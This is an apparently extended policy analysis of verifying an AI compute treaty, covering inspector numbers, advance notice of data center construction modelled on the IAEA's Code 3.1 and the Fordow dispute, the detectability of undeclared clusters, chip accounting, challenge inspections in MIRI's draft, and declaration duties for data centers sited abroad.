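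Finding enough inspectors would be harder. Staffing a hundred such sites day and night would take about 1,000 people, while the OPCW has roughly 100 inspectors. Having two resident inspectors work normal hours at each site, as at American nuclear power plants, would reduce the number to 200. A lighter schedule would use 50 inspector-days a year at each site and rely on cameras and seals the rest of the time. If the treaty covered 10,000 sites, even that schedule would require about 2,300 inspectors, each working 220 days a year.

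AI companies might also hire the inspectors away. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million a year. Losing inspectors would be a serious problem for checks on how a cluster is used, which require people who understand how developers train models. Site checks mostly require counting servers and tracing cables, which an experienced data center technician could do.

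## Advance notice of planned construction

Advance notice of a planned data center gives inspectors time to agree with the state on where they may go and how they will protect trade secrets. They can also watch the building go up, trace the cables and pipes before walls hide them, and install cameras before the first chips arrive. If states had to declare a data center only when it opened, inspectors would start with a finished building full of running chips.

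Requiring early notice would also make secret construction a breach of the treaty. Under MIRI's draft, a half-built data center without chips is not a covered cluster, so a rival that found a secret one could not call it a violation. The owner could claim that it meant to declare the site on opening day. With a notice requirement, the accuser would still have to show that the building is a data center, but not what anyone planned to do there.

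### Code 3.1 and the Fordow dispute

The IAEA has tried both late and early notice. Its agreement with Iran requires design information "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters a new facility, and leaves the exact timing to a secondary document, the subsidiary arrangements. Code 3.1 of these arrangements originally set the deadline at 180 days before the material arrived, so a state could lawfully build in secret for years. In 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the IAEA's Board changed the rule. The modified Code 3.1 requires preliminary design information as soon as a state decides to build a facility or authorises its construction, whichever comes first. Fuller information follows as design and construction proceed.

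According to New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations*, Iran accepted the modified code in February 2003, after a controversy over when it should have reported its enrichment plant at Natanz. In March 2007, Iran announced a return to the 180-day rule. The IAEA replied that neither side could change the arrangements alone.

On 21 September 2009, Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building another enrichment plant. Four days later, the United States, Britain and France revealed the project publicly, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed*. The plant was at Fordow, near Qom. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), inspectors first visited in late October and found construction at an advanced stage. The plant was designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, and had pipes and cables in place but no centrifuges.

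Iran planned to start the plant in 2011, so its letter was early under the 180-day rule. Under the modified code it was about two years late, even if construction began in the second half of 2007, as Iran said. That date suited Iran's case because it fell after Iran's announcement of March 2007. But the IAEA had satellite images of construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, and several governments alleged that design work on the plant began in 2006. Iran answered that the site was one of several emergency centres for various organisations, and that its nuclear agency took it over only in 2007, as a backup in case of an attack on Natanz. Later evidence suggests an earlier start. *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* (2019), published by FDD, a Washington think tank hostile to the Iranian government, links Fordow to a nuclear weapons programme of the early 2000s,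 relying on a photograph from an Iranian archive that Israel seized in 2018.

The IAEA concluded that Iran had failed in its obligations even if it had decided to build the plant in 2007. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) agreed, because Iran could not modify the arrangements without the IAEA's permission. It is less clear how serious the failure was. Six months before the plant was exposed, the IAEA's legal adviser told the Board that it was hard to call following the old timing for notice a breach of the safeguards agreement itself, because the agreement's wording was broad and the old rule had counted as compliance for some 22 years (*Statement by the Legal Adviser*, 2009).

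In 2010 the Security Council ordered Iran to apply the modified code (UN Security Council, 2011). Iran later applied it again, but stopped on 23 February 2021. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran was still the only state not applying the code among those with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement. It had publicly announced new reactors without sending the early design information.

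Governments obtained detailed information about Fordow's design without the notice rule, but the rule made the plant's undeclared construction a violation before it held any nuclear material. An AI treaty could avoid much of the legal argument over that rule by putting the notice deadline in its main text and barring any party from suspending it alone. The treaty should also define the "decision" that triggers notice, perhaps as the first construction contract, permit application or order for chips.

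### How long construction takes

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which has eight buildings, is a good example of the sequence. The table shows how much warning a duty to give notice at each stage would have provided before the first building was fully running. The dates come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, and the general figures for the grid and the shell come from Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center*.

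| Stage | Timing | Warning at Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and land | Before May 2024 | More than 16 months |
| Permits | Varies by local government | Depends on the permit |
| Grid connection | Four years on average in the US, from request to delivery | Unclear, since the site also uses its own gas turbines |
| Land clearing | Began 31 May 2024 | 16 months |
| Shell | 18–24 months in most US markets, about 13 at Abilene | About 5 months, if the duty fell when the roof was finished |
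| Cooling | In place by 28 June 2025 | 3 months |
| Chips | First racks arrived in June 2025 | 3 months |
| Start-up | About 26 September 2025 | None |

The five months for the roof is Epoch AI's default assumption and was not observed at Abilene. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation when it has no better evidence.

Other sites have taken longer to build. At one in Epoch AI's database, builders began clearing land in November 2021, and the first building started running in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the usual lead time at one to two years for a data center and two to three years for a very large one or its power plant. A rule like the modified Code 3.1 would therefore usually give a treaty body more than a year to prepare. Under a rule like the old one, notice of Abilene would have been due in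 December 2024, 180 days before the first chips arrived and half a year after land clearing began.

A request for a grid connection may be the earliest trigger for notice, but it is a poor one on its own because developers can avoid the connection queue by generating their own power. At least three of the seven Stargate sites will do so, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Land clearing gives less warning but is easier to verify, because low-resolution satellite images are available about every three days in clear weather. A treaty could require a preliminary notice when a developer decides to build and a firm notice, with a map and a timetable, before land clearing begins.

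### Announced and observed progress

Company announcements are a weak substitute for a formal notice. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares them with satellite images of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On 15 October 2024, the builder, Khazna, announced a 100 MW data center with 20 halls and said that it had broken ground. An image from the day before confirms the groundbreaking. An image from May already shows two fenced construction yards, but an observer could not have told from it what would be built there.

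Khazna's later claims were less accurate. On 21 April 2025, it reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and what appears to be the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had also promised that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but its April statement gave December 2026 for the initial phase, which fits the images much better.

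A treaty should require states to report construction stages that a satellite can confirm, such as cleared land, finished foundations and a closed roof. Images taken before the roof goes on can also show how the owner plans to arrange the racks, which the roof then hides from above.

FAS used its second case study, of xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, to show how to recognise equipment rather than to track construction, because the site was already running. The study also reports that local authorities had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from an aircraft in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. It received approval for 15 permanent ones in July, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Local residents could check the number of turbines against the permits, and inspectors could check a site against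 a treaty notice in the same way.

According to FAS, satellite images work well for tracking construction at a known site but poorly for finding data centers whose locations are unknown. Advance notices would supply those locations. The FAS author also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the two sources are not fully independent.

### Conversions, expansions and cancelled projects

Colossus was also an unusually fast conversion. Work on the former Electrolux factory began on 24 April 2024, and 131 days later, on 2 September, the site had 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Because the shell already existed, a duty that began with land clearing would never have applied. But the old 180-day rule, counting back from 11 August, when the first 25,000 H100-equivalents were in place, would have required notice in mid-February, ten weeks before the work started.

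An AI treaty could require notice when a company decides to build, and in any case at least 180 days before the first chips arrive. A company that decided later than that would have to delay the chips' arrival, which is a real drawback in such a fast-moving industry. But without a minimum period, inspectors would have the least time to prepare for the fastest projects.

It is harder to tell when a state decided to build a facility if it converted an existing site. Iran said it had converted Fordow, so images of the earlier construction could not prove when it decided to enrich uranium there. For data centers, chip orders and requests for more power would be better evidence of when the decision was made than the age of the building.

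Abilene grew in phases, from 127,000 H100-equivalents when its first building opened to about 1.02 million when the last two opened in November 2026. A single notice could cover all eight buildings if it gave a date for each and the state reported any changes. But capacity can also grow without new buildings. Colossus 1 doubled to 200,000 H100-equivalents by February 2025 and reached 276,000 that July, all in the same converted factory. The duty to notify should therefore apply to any planned increase above a set size, including increases within existing buildings.

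States should have to report only the phases that a developer has decided to build, not every rumoured one. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 170 MW of IT power, and Epoch AI projects 351 MW in early 2028. An unconfirmed second phase could bring the campus to as many as 50 buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, but it would not belong in a notice unless Huawei had decided to build it. A notice should also remain in force if the site's customer changes. For example, OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft then joined the same builder, Crusoe, on the adjacent 900 MW site.

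Some planned projects shrink or never happen. Crusoe cut its planned Goodnight data center in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four. In Lordstown, Ohio, the seventh Stargate site had some cleared land in early 2026 but no large data center under construction. If a treaty treated every press release as a decision to build, its register would fill with such cases. States could instead confirm or withdraw each notice once a year, and inspectors could wait for visible work before visiting. If a state padded its list to look stronger, satellite images would soon show that the sites were empty.

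The hardest change to notice is a switch from ordinary servers to AI chips. A hall with 1,000 ordinary racks drawing 10 kilowatts each uses 10 MW. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing capacity to power, that could run nearly 12,000 H100-equivalents, enough to cross a threshold of 10,000. The owner would need denser racks and better cooling but perhaps no new building or substation, so might never have to file a construction notice. The 14 days' notice that MIRI proposes for chip transfers would leave inspectors little time. Epoch AI estimates that buying chips on this scale takes about half a year, so a duty to report the order would give inspectors several months.

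### Filings that already exist

Much of the information for a notice already reaches some public authority. In the United States, the useful documents include:

- air-quality permits, which list the backup generators and their capacity
- water and building permits
- tax agreements with local governments, such as the one for Goodnight
- requests for large new connections to the grid
- stock-market filings, such as the one in which SpaceX gave chip numbers for the phases of Colossus 2

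Some permit applications and regulatory filings for data centers are very detailed. The air permit application for the first two buildings at the Abilene data center contains blueprints, and a Texas regulatory filing gave the expected completion date of four data halls. A national authority could collect these documents and forward the relevant parts to the treaty body, so companies would have little extra paperwork.

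The filings still have gaps. They rarely specify which chips a company will install, and Epoch AI warns that plans change after approval. Backup generators may cover only part of a site's power. Online records vary across the United States and even more across the world, so some governments would have to create a reporting system first. Equipment can also arrive before its permit, as the turbines in Memphis did.

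### Secrecy and signals to rivals

Companies have good commercial reasons to object to advance notice. A developer that is still buying land may have to pay more if its plans leak, and competitors could learn its future capacity years ahead. To reduce these risks, the treaty body could keep notices confidential, and the duty to notify could begin only once the developer controls the land. In the United States, public filings often reveal much of this information anyway. The objection is stronger in countries that publish few permits, because notices would reveal much more than outsiders know today.

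Governments may worry more about signalling a build-up. A state that learns of five new campuses across the border might start five of its own, and early notice would give it more time to do so. Satellites would reveal most large campuses once construction began, so the main effect of notice would be to reveal projects while they were still being planned. Notice could also calm a rival that had believed overly optimistic public timetables. Khazna's first timetable was more than a year too optimistic, and a government that relied on such claims would overestimate its competitor. Whether notices slow a race or speed it up probably depends on whether the treaty also limits what each side may build.

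A state that fears attack has a more serious reason not to announce construction. Iran said it built Fordow because of military threats to Natanz, and in June 2025 attacks affected Fordow and six other declared facilities that had held nuclear material. A year later, the IAEA still did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan. Neither the modified code nor a Security Council order has overcome Iran's motive for secrecy.

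## How large an undeclared facility could remain unfound

Inspections and construction notices cover sites that a state declares. Nobody can prove that a country has no other data centers, because a small enough one looks like any other building. A treaty body can at most rule out, with reasonable confidence, undeclared facilities above some size. Whether that is enough depends on what a site just below that size could compute before anyone found it.

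### Detection at four sizes

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how well existing search methods work as facilities get smaller.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | If nobody hides the site | If the owner hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Searchers can find it | Hard to hide, but searchers cannot fully rule it out |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Searchers can find most such sites, mainly by satellite | Searchers cannot rule it out |
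| 1,000 | 1 MW | Much harder, because its cooling resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's | Harder still |
| 100 | 100 kW | No distinctive sign from outside, since it fits in a 12-metre container | No distinctive sign from outside |

The sharp change at 10,000 rests on a single open study, Joshua Clymer's satellite-image classifier, which recognised every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. The study therefore provides no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller facilities and that intelligence agencies may have unpublished abilities. They also describe deliberate hiding as under-investigated, so the last column of the table is a judgement rather than a measurement.

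Most of the search would probably be on land. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) describes hidden sites on land as easier to run than underwater ones, mainly because large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance.

### Counting the missing chips

Searchers can also start from chip sales and ask how many chips have no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten do this with Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset that combines company disclosures with analysts' estimates. Of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that buyers had acquired by the end of 2025, they could trace 15.7 million to a particular company. Chinese buyers as a group held another 1.12 million, and a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners held 3.36 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of this remainder too, leaving about a million unaccounted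 for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. (They write of "chips", but the figures match Epoch AI's totals in H100-equivalents.)

Many of the smaller owners are well known. Epoch AI says the most important group is probably specialist cloud companies. The largest, CoreWeave, had 850 MW of active data center capacity, enough for roughly 500,000 to 700,000 H100s.

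The limit of a million still has three weaknesses. The most serious is that the dataset records who owns the chips but not where they are. It can expose a secret buyer, but if a company on the list put some of its chips in an undeclared building, perhaps at its government's request, the dataset would not show it. A state planning to break a treaty would be more likely to use such a company than an unknown one.

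Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Epoch AI's main figure for China excludes smuggled chips, so the sales data may list some of them under a buyer who no longer has them.

The estimates are also too imprecise to show whether a million H100-equivalents are missing, because an error of 5% in the total would be just as large. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a total about five million lower than the later figure for the end of 2025, although some of the difference may be new deliveries.

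The ownership figures stop at the end of 2025, and the stock of chips has grown since then. Epoch AI's database of sites allows a rough update. Assuming one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, its 99 sites held about 16 million H100-equivalents in late November 2026. If those sites represent 45% of the world's capacity, the world total is about 35 million, though Epoch AI's range for that percentage gives a total anywhere from 20 million to 52 million. If one in twenty of these is still untraceable, the upper limit on a hidden cluster rises to about 1.7 million, more than the capacity of Colossus 2. Chip accounting by outsiders therefore cannot rule out even a very large hidden site, so satellites are needed for that.

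However, researchers have become better at locating chips. When Koopmanschap and Barten consulted the database, it covered only 15% of the world's stock. In September 2026, Epoch AI also began estimating how much compute five leading developers use (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). These estimates would help a treaty body only if it could match them to buildings.

A treaty's own chip register would be much more precise than these outside estimates. If it recorded every new chip at the factory, the hidden stock could not grow, and inspectors would only have to find chips sold before the treaty. Scher and Thiergart recommend relying mainly on chip tracking because the supply chain is narrow and secret data centers may be hard to detect. Hidden chips would usually wear out within a few years, though better algorithms would make the surviving ones more useful.

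### How quickly a hidden site could break a limit

A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, doing 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed, would deliver:

10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

At that speed, the site would take about three days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft bans training. MIRI estimates 1.2 days for such a site because it assumes faster arithmetic. In a year, the site could do 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

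| H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | FLOP in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 293 days | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 100 | 293 days | 80 years | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

Searchers therefore need to find a site before its run ends. Suppose they have a 50% chance each year of discovering a hidden site with 10,000 H100s, and that the chance is the same every day. They would have a 43% chance of finding it during a 293-day run, but only a 0.6% chance during a three-day run. Their chance of stopping the short run depends almost entirely on finding the site before the run starts. If preparing the site took 131 days, as the conversion of Colossus 1 did, searchers would have a 22% chance, at the same daily odds, of finding it before the three-day run ended.

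A late discovery would still prove the violation and stop further training at the site, but it would not recover the model, which the owner could already have copied elsewhere.

### False alarms

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose there is one hidden site among a million buildings, and a detector flags 99% of hidden sites but also 1% of ordinary buildings. It would almost certainly flag the site, but also about 10,000 ordinary buildings, so each flagged building would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the hidden site.

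Inspectors searching for small undeclared sites could realistically face a million candidate locations. The United States has millions of mid-size commercial electricity customers, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and a site with 100 H100-equivalents would use no more power than many of them. About 43% of American commercial buildings also have packaged air-conditioning units of a kind that could cool such a site.

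Larger sites are easier to recognise, and fewer other buildings resemble them. A site with a constant load of 10 MW could be a smelter, a paper mill, a chip factory, a large hospital campus or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified. If there were 5,000 such places, the same detector would raise only 50 false alarms.

A second method would help a great deal if it made different mistakes. A method of the same quality would cut the 10,000 false alarms in the first example to about 100, and a third would cut them to one. The chance that the real site was still on the list would fall only slightly, to 97%. But if the second method wrongly flagged the same buildings as the first, it would remove almost none of the false alarms. Aerial photographs could have this problem because, although they are sharper than satellite images, they still show only the outside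 of a building.

An inspection can settle most of the remaining cases. Scher and colleagues point out that anyone inside a large data center can tell immediately what it is. But their draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in one country. At that rate, checking 100 suspicious buildings in one country would take five years, and checking 10,000 would take 500.

False alarms are also dangerous. Article XII of the draft lets states sabotage or bomb a site as a last resort if they have credible evidence that someone there is trying to develop superintelligence, so a false alarm from a weak detector could lead a government to attack a factory.

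### Combining sources

Scher and colleagues rate how useful different methods would be to foreign governments checking one another. The table gives some of their ratings.

| Method | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain records | Very | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Whistleblowers | Very | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Inspections | Very | Very | Very | Very | Somewhat |
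| Satellites and aircraft | Very | Very | Somewhat | No rating | No rating |
| Power monitoring | Very | Very | No rating | No rating | No rating |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |

These are expert judgements, and the rating for whistleblowers at the smallest sites looks generous. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. A cluster of 16 chips may need only one or two people, who may not want to report it.

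The methods are most useful in sequence. Sales records might show that a distributor cannot account for 8,000 chips. In interviews, its staff might name a town, and satellite images could then show which buildings there have enough power and cooling to run them, so inspectors would have to visit only those few. Even a secret government project will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point, according to Scher and colleagues, and foreign inspectors could check a sample of the sales records.

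The chance that a site remains unfound depends heavily on whether the detection methods fail independently, as Baker and colleagues largely expect of their six layers. If four methods each have a 50% chance of finding a site and fail independently, the chance that all four miss it is about 6%. If the state instead keeps the secret so well in one case in five that every method fails, the chance that all four miss the site rises to about 22%, even if each method still succeeds half the time on average. Adding more methods that also fail in those cases could not bring it below 20%.

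Some detection methods will probably fail together. Whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence all depend on the people who know about the site, so a small and loyal staff would weaken all three. Sales records and electricity records both come from companies that a government may control. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining satellite images with power monitoring because these two methods are more independent of each other, but both become less useful as a site gets smaller. Two intelligence agencies may also report the same site because they heard about it from the same informant, in which case the second report adds very little.

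The best combinations of evidence therefore come from sources that different people control. The suspected government does not control a foreign manufacturer's sales records or another state's satellites, so adding either would help more than interviewing the same staff again.

### Whistleblowers and challenge inspections in MIRI's draft

Article X of MIRI's draft would give these methods a legal basis. States could monitor one another with national technical means, such as satellites, and would promise not to interfere with such monitoring or deliberately conceal anything to defeat it. Trying to hide a site from satellites would therefore be a violation in itself. The coalition's technical body would collect what states chose to share and pass all of it to the United States and China, which would also run their own verification.

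The article protects anyone who reports a violation in good faith, including employees, contractors, suppliers and officials. The violations it names include undeclared data centers and hidden chips. States would have to prevent retaliation against whistleblowers and their families, provide confidential ways to report, and offer asylum and safe travel. Confidentiality agreements could not prevent such reports. Scher and colleagues note that nuclear safeguards have no comparable protection. The draft doesn't offer rewards. Rewards could bring in more reports, but they might look like paying citizens to betray their country.

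These promises would matter most in a country whose government was hiding a data center, but they would also be least reliable there, because that government would have little reason to protect the person who exposed it. Asylum would help only those who could leave. But the people working on a secret project might fear superintelligence themselves, and Scher and colleagues expect this to make some of them willing to talk.

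If a state suspected a site, it could first ask the other government for an explanation, which would be due within five days. It could also request a challenge inspection, subject to these rules:

- There must be credible information about dangerous AI activities.
- The coalition's Executive Council must approve the inspection by consensus.
- The state must give access within 24 hours of the Council's decision.
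- Until then, officials from other states may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.
- Both the inspected state and the state that asked for the inspection must approve the inspectors.
- Inspectors may report only what is relevant to the agreement.

The 24-hour deadline seems short enough for a large site, because nobody could remove 10,000 chips in that time without officials at the gate noticing. A few dozen chips would be easier to move, so exit searches matter more at small sites.

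The need for consensus is a much bigger weakness. The Council would initially consist of the United States and China, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) confirms that it would decide unanimously, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections, does not let the accused state refuse. An earlier version of the draft, *Article X* in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, let the treaty agency itself conduct challenge inspections.

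A refusal would still give the other side some evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could treat failure to cooperate as a violation, or presume that the state is hiding something. This would be difficult under MIRI's draft, because a country that used its veto would be exercising a right under the agreement. Drafters could fix this by excluding the accused state from the vote, but the two governments might then refuse to sign, which is presumably why the draft gives them a veto.

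### Whether rivals could accept the remaining doubt

On a hopeful view, hidden sites large enough to matter would probably be found. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents uses about 100 MW, needs a large workforce and takes months to build. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence community to notice most large projects that involve many researchers and AI chips. A state considering a violation would also have to worry about detection methods it did not know about and the consequences of being caught.

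The opposing view is that rivals would need more certainty than these methods can provide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers could not rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and that monitoring under a treaty would then cover only the compute that states chose to show. They think finding hidden capacity is the part of verification most likely to fail as thresholds drop. Scher and colleagues warn that the agreement could collapse if the United States and China were not confident that the other had declared everything, even if neither was cheating. They want governments to start gathering intelligence on each other's clusters before any agreement takes effect.

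The evidence suggests that an undeclared site of 100,000 H100-equivalents or more would be found, but that a site of 1,000 or fewer could remain unfound unless a chip register is in place. There is too little public evidence to decide for a site of 10,000, and the answer may depend on classified capabilities.

A hidden site of that size matters more under a stricter treaty. If the treaty only required states to declare and monitor their largest clusters, a secret site with 10,000 H100s would give its owner little advantage. It would have less than 1% of the capacity of Colossus 2 and would need four years to do the computation used to train Grok 4. Under MIRI's ban, the same site could do a hundred times the permitted amount of training in ten months while rivals that complied stayed below the limit. A stricter treaty therefore requires verifiers to find much smaller sites and gives states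 a stronger reason to hide them.

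## Facilities in another country

Up to three states can have a claim on the same data center: the host state, the home state of the company that operates it, and the home state of the tenant. If a treaty required each party to declare "its" clusters, two of them might report the same chips, or each might leave the reporting to another. The treaty therefore has to specify which connection between a state and a site creates the duty to declare.

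### Territory, nationality and control

Responsibility for declaring a facility is usually based on territory. A state may regulate what happens within its borders, so the host state would declare every cluster there, whoever ran it.

International law also lets a state regulate its nationals abroad, including companies. The United States and China legally require their companies to hand over data stored in other countries, as Richardson, Yi and colleagues note in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2026). They add that a legal claim does not amount to control. Whether a government can obtain a company's records or restrict the use of its chips abroad depends on the company's cooperation, the government's power to enforce its orders, and its agreements with other states.

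Arms-control treaties add control as a third basis. In the IAEA's template, INFCIRC/153, a state accepts safeguards on its civilian nuclear work "within its territory, under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere". The word "anywhere" extends the duty beyond any state's borders, which would also matter for clusters at sea or in orbit.

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses different wording for different duties. A state must destroy chemical weapons production facilities that it "owns or possesses" and those in "any place under its jurisdiction or control", according to the English text published by Japan's trade ministry, METI. The duty to keep toxic chemicals in peaceful use applies on a state's territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control, according to VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures*.

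Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each state to prohibit people and companies from carrying out banned activities on its territory or in other places under its jurisdiction. The state must also not permit such activities in any place under its control. Finally, it must extend its criminal law to its nationals anywhere in the world. This last duty covers only "natural persons", meaning human beings, so a state would have to prosecute a citizen who made nerve agent abroad, but the clause does not require it to prosecute a company for doing the same.

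That gap would be serious in an AI treaty because companies run most of the largest clusters. The treaty would have to explicitly cover companies operating abroad and their subsidiaries. Otherwise, an American operator could run a foreign site through a company registered in the host state, and that company would normally count as a national of that state.

Control is the vaguest of the three bases. IAI, an Italian institute for international affairs, noted that the Convention's draft text did not define "any place under its control", and the phrase remains in Article VII. In a rented data center, the host state's police can close the building, the operator can switch off the chips, and the tenant decides what the chips compute. For site declarations, the treaty should define control as power over the building and the hardware, because a tenant's control ends with the rental.

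| Basis for the duty | American company's site in the United Arab Emirates | Malaysian company's site, rented by a Chinese developer | Sites left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | The Emirates declare it | Malaysia declares it | All sites in states outside the treaty |
| Operator's nationality | The United States declares it | Malaysia declares it | Sites run by companies from states outside the treaty |
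| Control | Unclear without a definition | Unclear without a definition | Depends on the definition |

Using all three bases would leave the fewest gaps, but one cluster could then appear in the register three times. The treaty body could remove duplicates by matching serial numbers. Double counting would be a bigger problem if the treaty limited each state's total capacity, since the same chips could count toward two states' limits.

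A reasonable solution is for the host state to declare the site and for the operator's home state to report it separately, with the site counting only towards the host's total. The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules, contained in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, offer a precedent. When one party transfers a Schedule 1 chemical to another, both must notify the treaty body at least 30 days in advance. If a host left out a foreign-run site, the home state's report would reveal the omission unless that state left it out too.

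The Convention also makes a state answer to the inspectors for its facilities on another party's territory. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines that state as the "inspected State Party". It has the rights and duties of an inspection, and the host must help inspectors reach the site. Both states have a say over which inspectors may come. These rules cover facilities "of another State", which seems to describe a military base better than a private factory. An AI treaty could use the rules for a government's clusters on its bases abroad.

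### Who runs data centers outside the United States

Reports from home states would be most useful if companies from a few countries ran many of the world's data centers. Richardson and colleagues tested whether this is the case using 775 projects in 123 countries, excluding the United States. In 2024, they searched for projects in 193 countries by asking Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects". When that gave no clear result, they searched Google and industry databases. They reviewed every entry by hand and recorded no facts directly from Perplexity's summaries.

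The sample includes existing and planned projects with a total value of $360 billion. A company counted as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services from it.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of value in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic company, outside the US and China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
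| Other foreign company | 12% | negligible | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies thus run fairly few of the projects, but these include many of the most expensive. Their 48% share of the value could be too low, because projects with no known operator make up more than a third of the total. If American companies ran all of those too, their share would be 84%. Their share of the value of projects with a known operator is 75%. Richardson and colleagues estimate that adding foreign sites run by American companies would raise the share of world computing capacity within reach of US law from 54% to about 76%.

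Investment is a rough proxy for compute, because large buyers get discounts and construction costs vary between countries. Many projects have no published value, and money announced for a data center may pay for ordinary servers or never be spent. About 12% of the projects had run into delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks. China publishes little about its own projects, so the sample probably understates the role of Chinese companies. Asking about "sovereign" projects may also have favoured government-backed projects over ordinary commercial ones.

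The age of the data may matter even more. The whole sample is worth only about ten times Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, was founded in May 2025, after the data collection ended. It has eleven data centers of 200 MW each under construction, according to the analyst firm theCUBE Research. At Colossus 2's cost per megawatt, they would be worth about $83 billion. If Humain ran them itself, adding them to the sample would cut the American share from 48% to 39%.

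The study is still good evidence that data centers are often outside their operator's home country. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports on a study of nine American, Chinese and European cloud providers, which found 225 cloud regions, or groups of large connected data centers. Of these regions, 132 had AI hardware. A treaty body could learn about all of them from the governments of the handful of countries where the nine providers are based.

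### An American operator in the Gulf

Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates are a fairly simple case. The Emirates would declare any covered cluster there, and the United States would report it as a site run by an American company. If the Emirates stayed outside the treaty, the American report might be the only one.

After an event like the drone strikes of March 2026, inspectors would need help from both governments to account for any AI chips in the damaged buildings. Amazon would have the chips' serial numbers, but the Emirates would control access to the wreckage.

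Humain's sites could be more complicated. Each could run about 200,000 H100-equivalents at one kilowatt apiece, enough to count as a covered cluster under every threshold proposed so far. According to theCUBE Research, Humain has a $10 billion partnership with the American chip company AMD for 500 MW of compute, and an agreement with xAI. If xAI, now SpaceXAI, rented a whole site that Humain owned and operated, Saudi Arabia would have to declare it, both because the site was on Saudi territory and because its operator was Saudi. The chips and the developer would be American, but the United States would have to report the site only if the treaty also covered tenants.

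### A Chinese tenant in Southeast Asia

Chinese developers rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia partly because of American export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but as Ansari points out, these controls alone cannot stop a Chinese company from using the same chips through a foreign cloud provider. The November 2026 US restriction on remote access may prevent some of this use.

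Suppose a Malaysian company rents 20,000 H100-equivalents to a Chinese developer for 90 days. At half of peak speed with 8-bit numbers, the developer could do about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 30% of the computation used to train Grok 4, and take the finished model home as a file. Malaysia would declare the cluster, but China would have nothing to declare because the site is not on its territory and no Chinese company operates it. The site would not count as Chinese in the study of 775 projects either, because the study's percentages are based on who operates each site.

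The gap is larger if the developer spreads its work over several countries. It could rent 4,000 H100-equivalents at one site in each of five countries. If the treaty's threshold were 5,000 and the sites held nothing else, none of the five hosts would have to declare its site. Only the developer and perhaps its government would know that the total was 20,000, although training across the sites would be less efficient.

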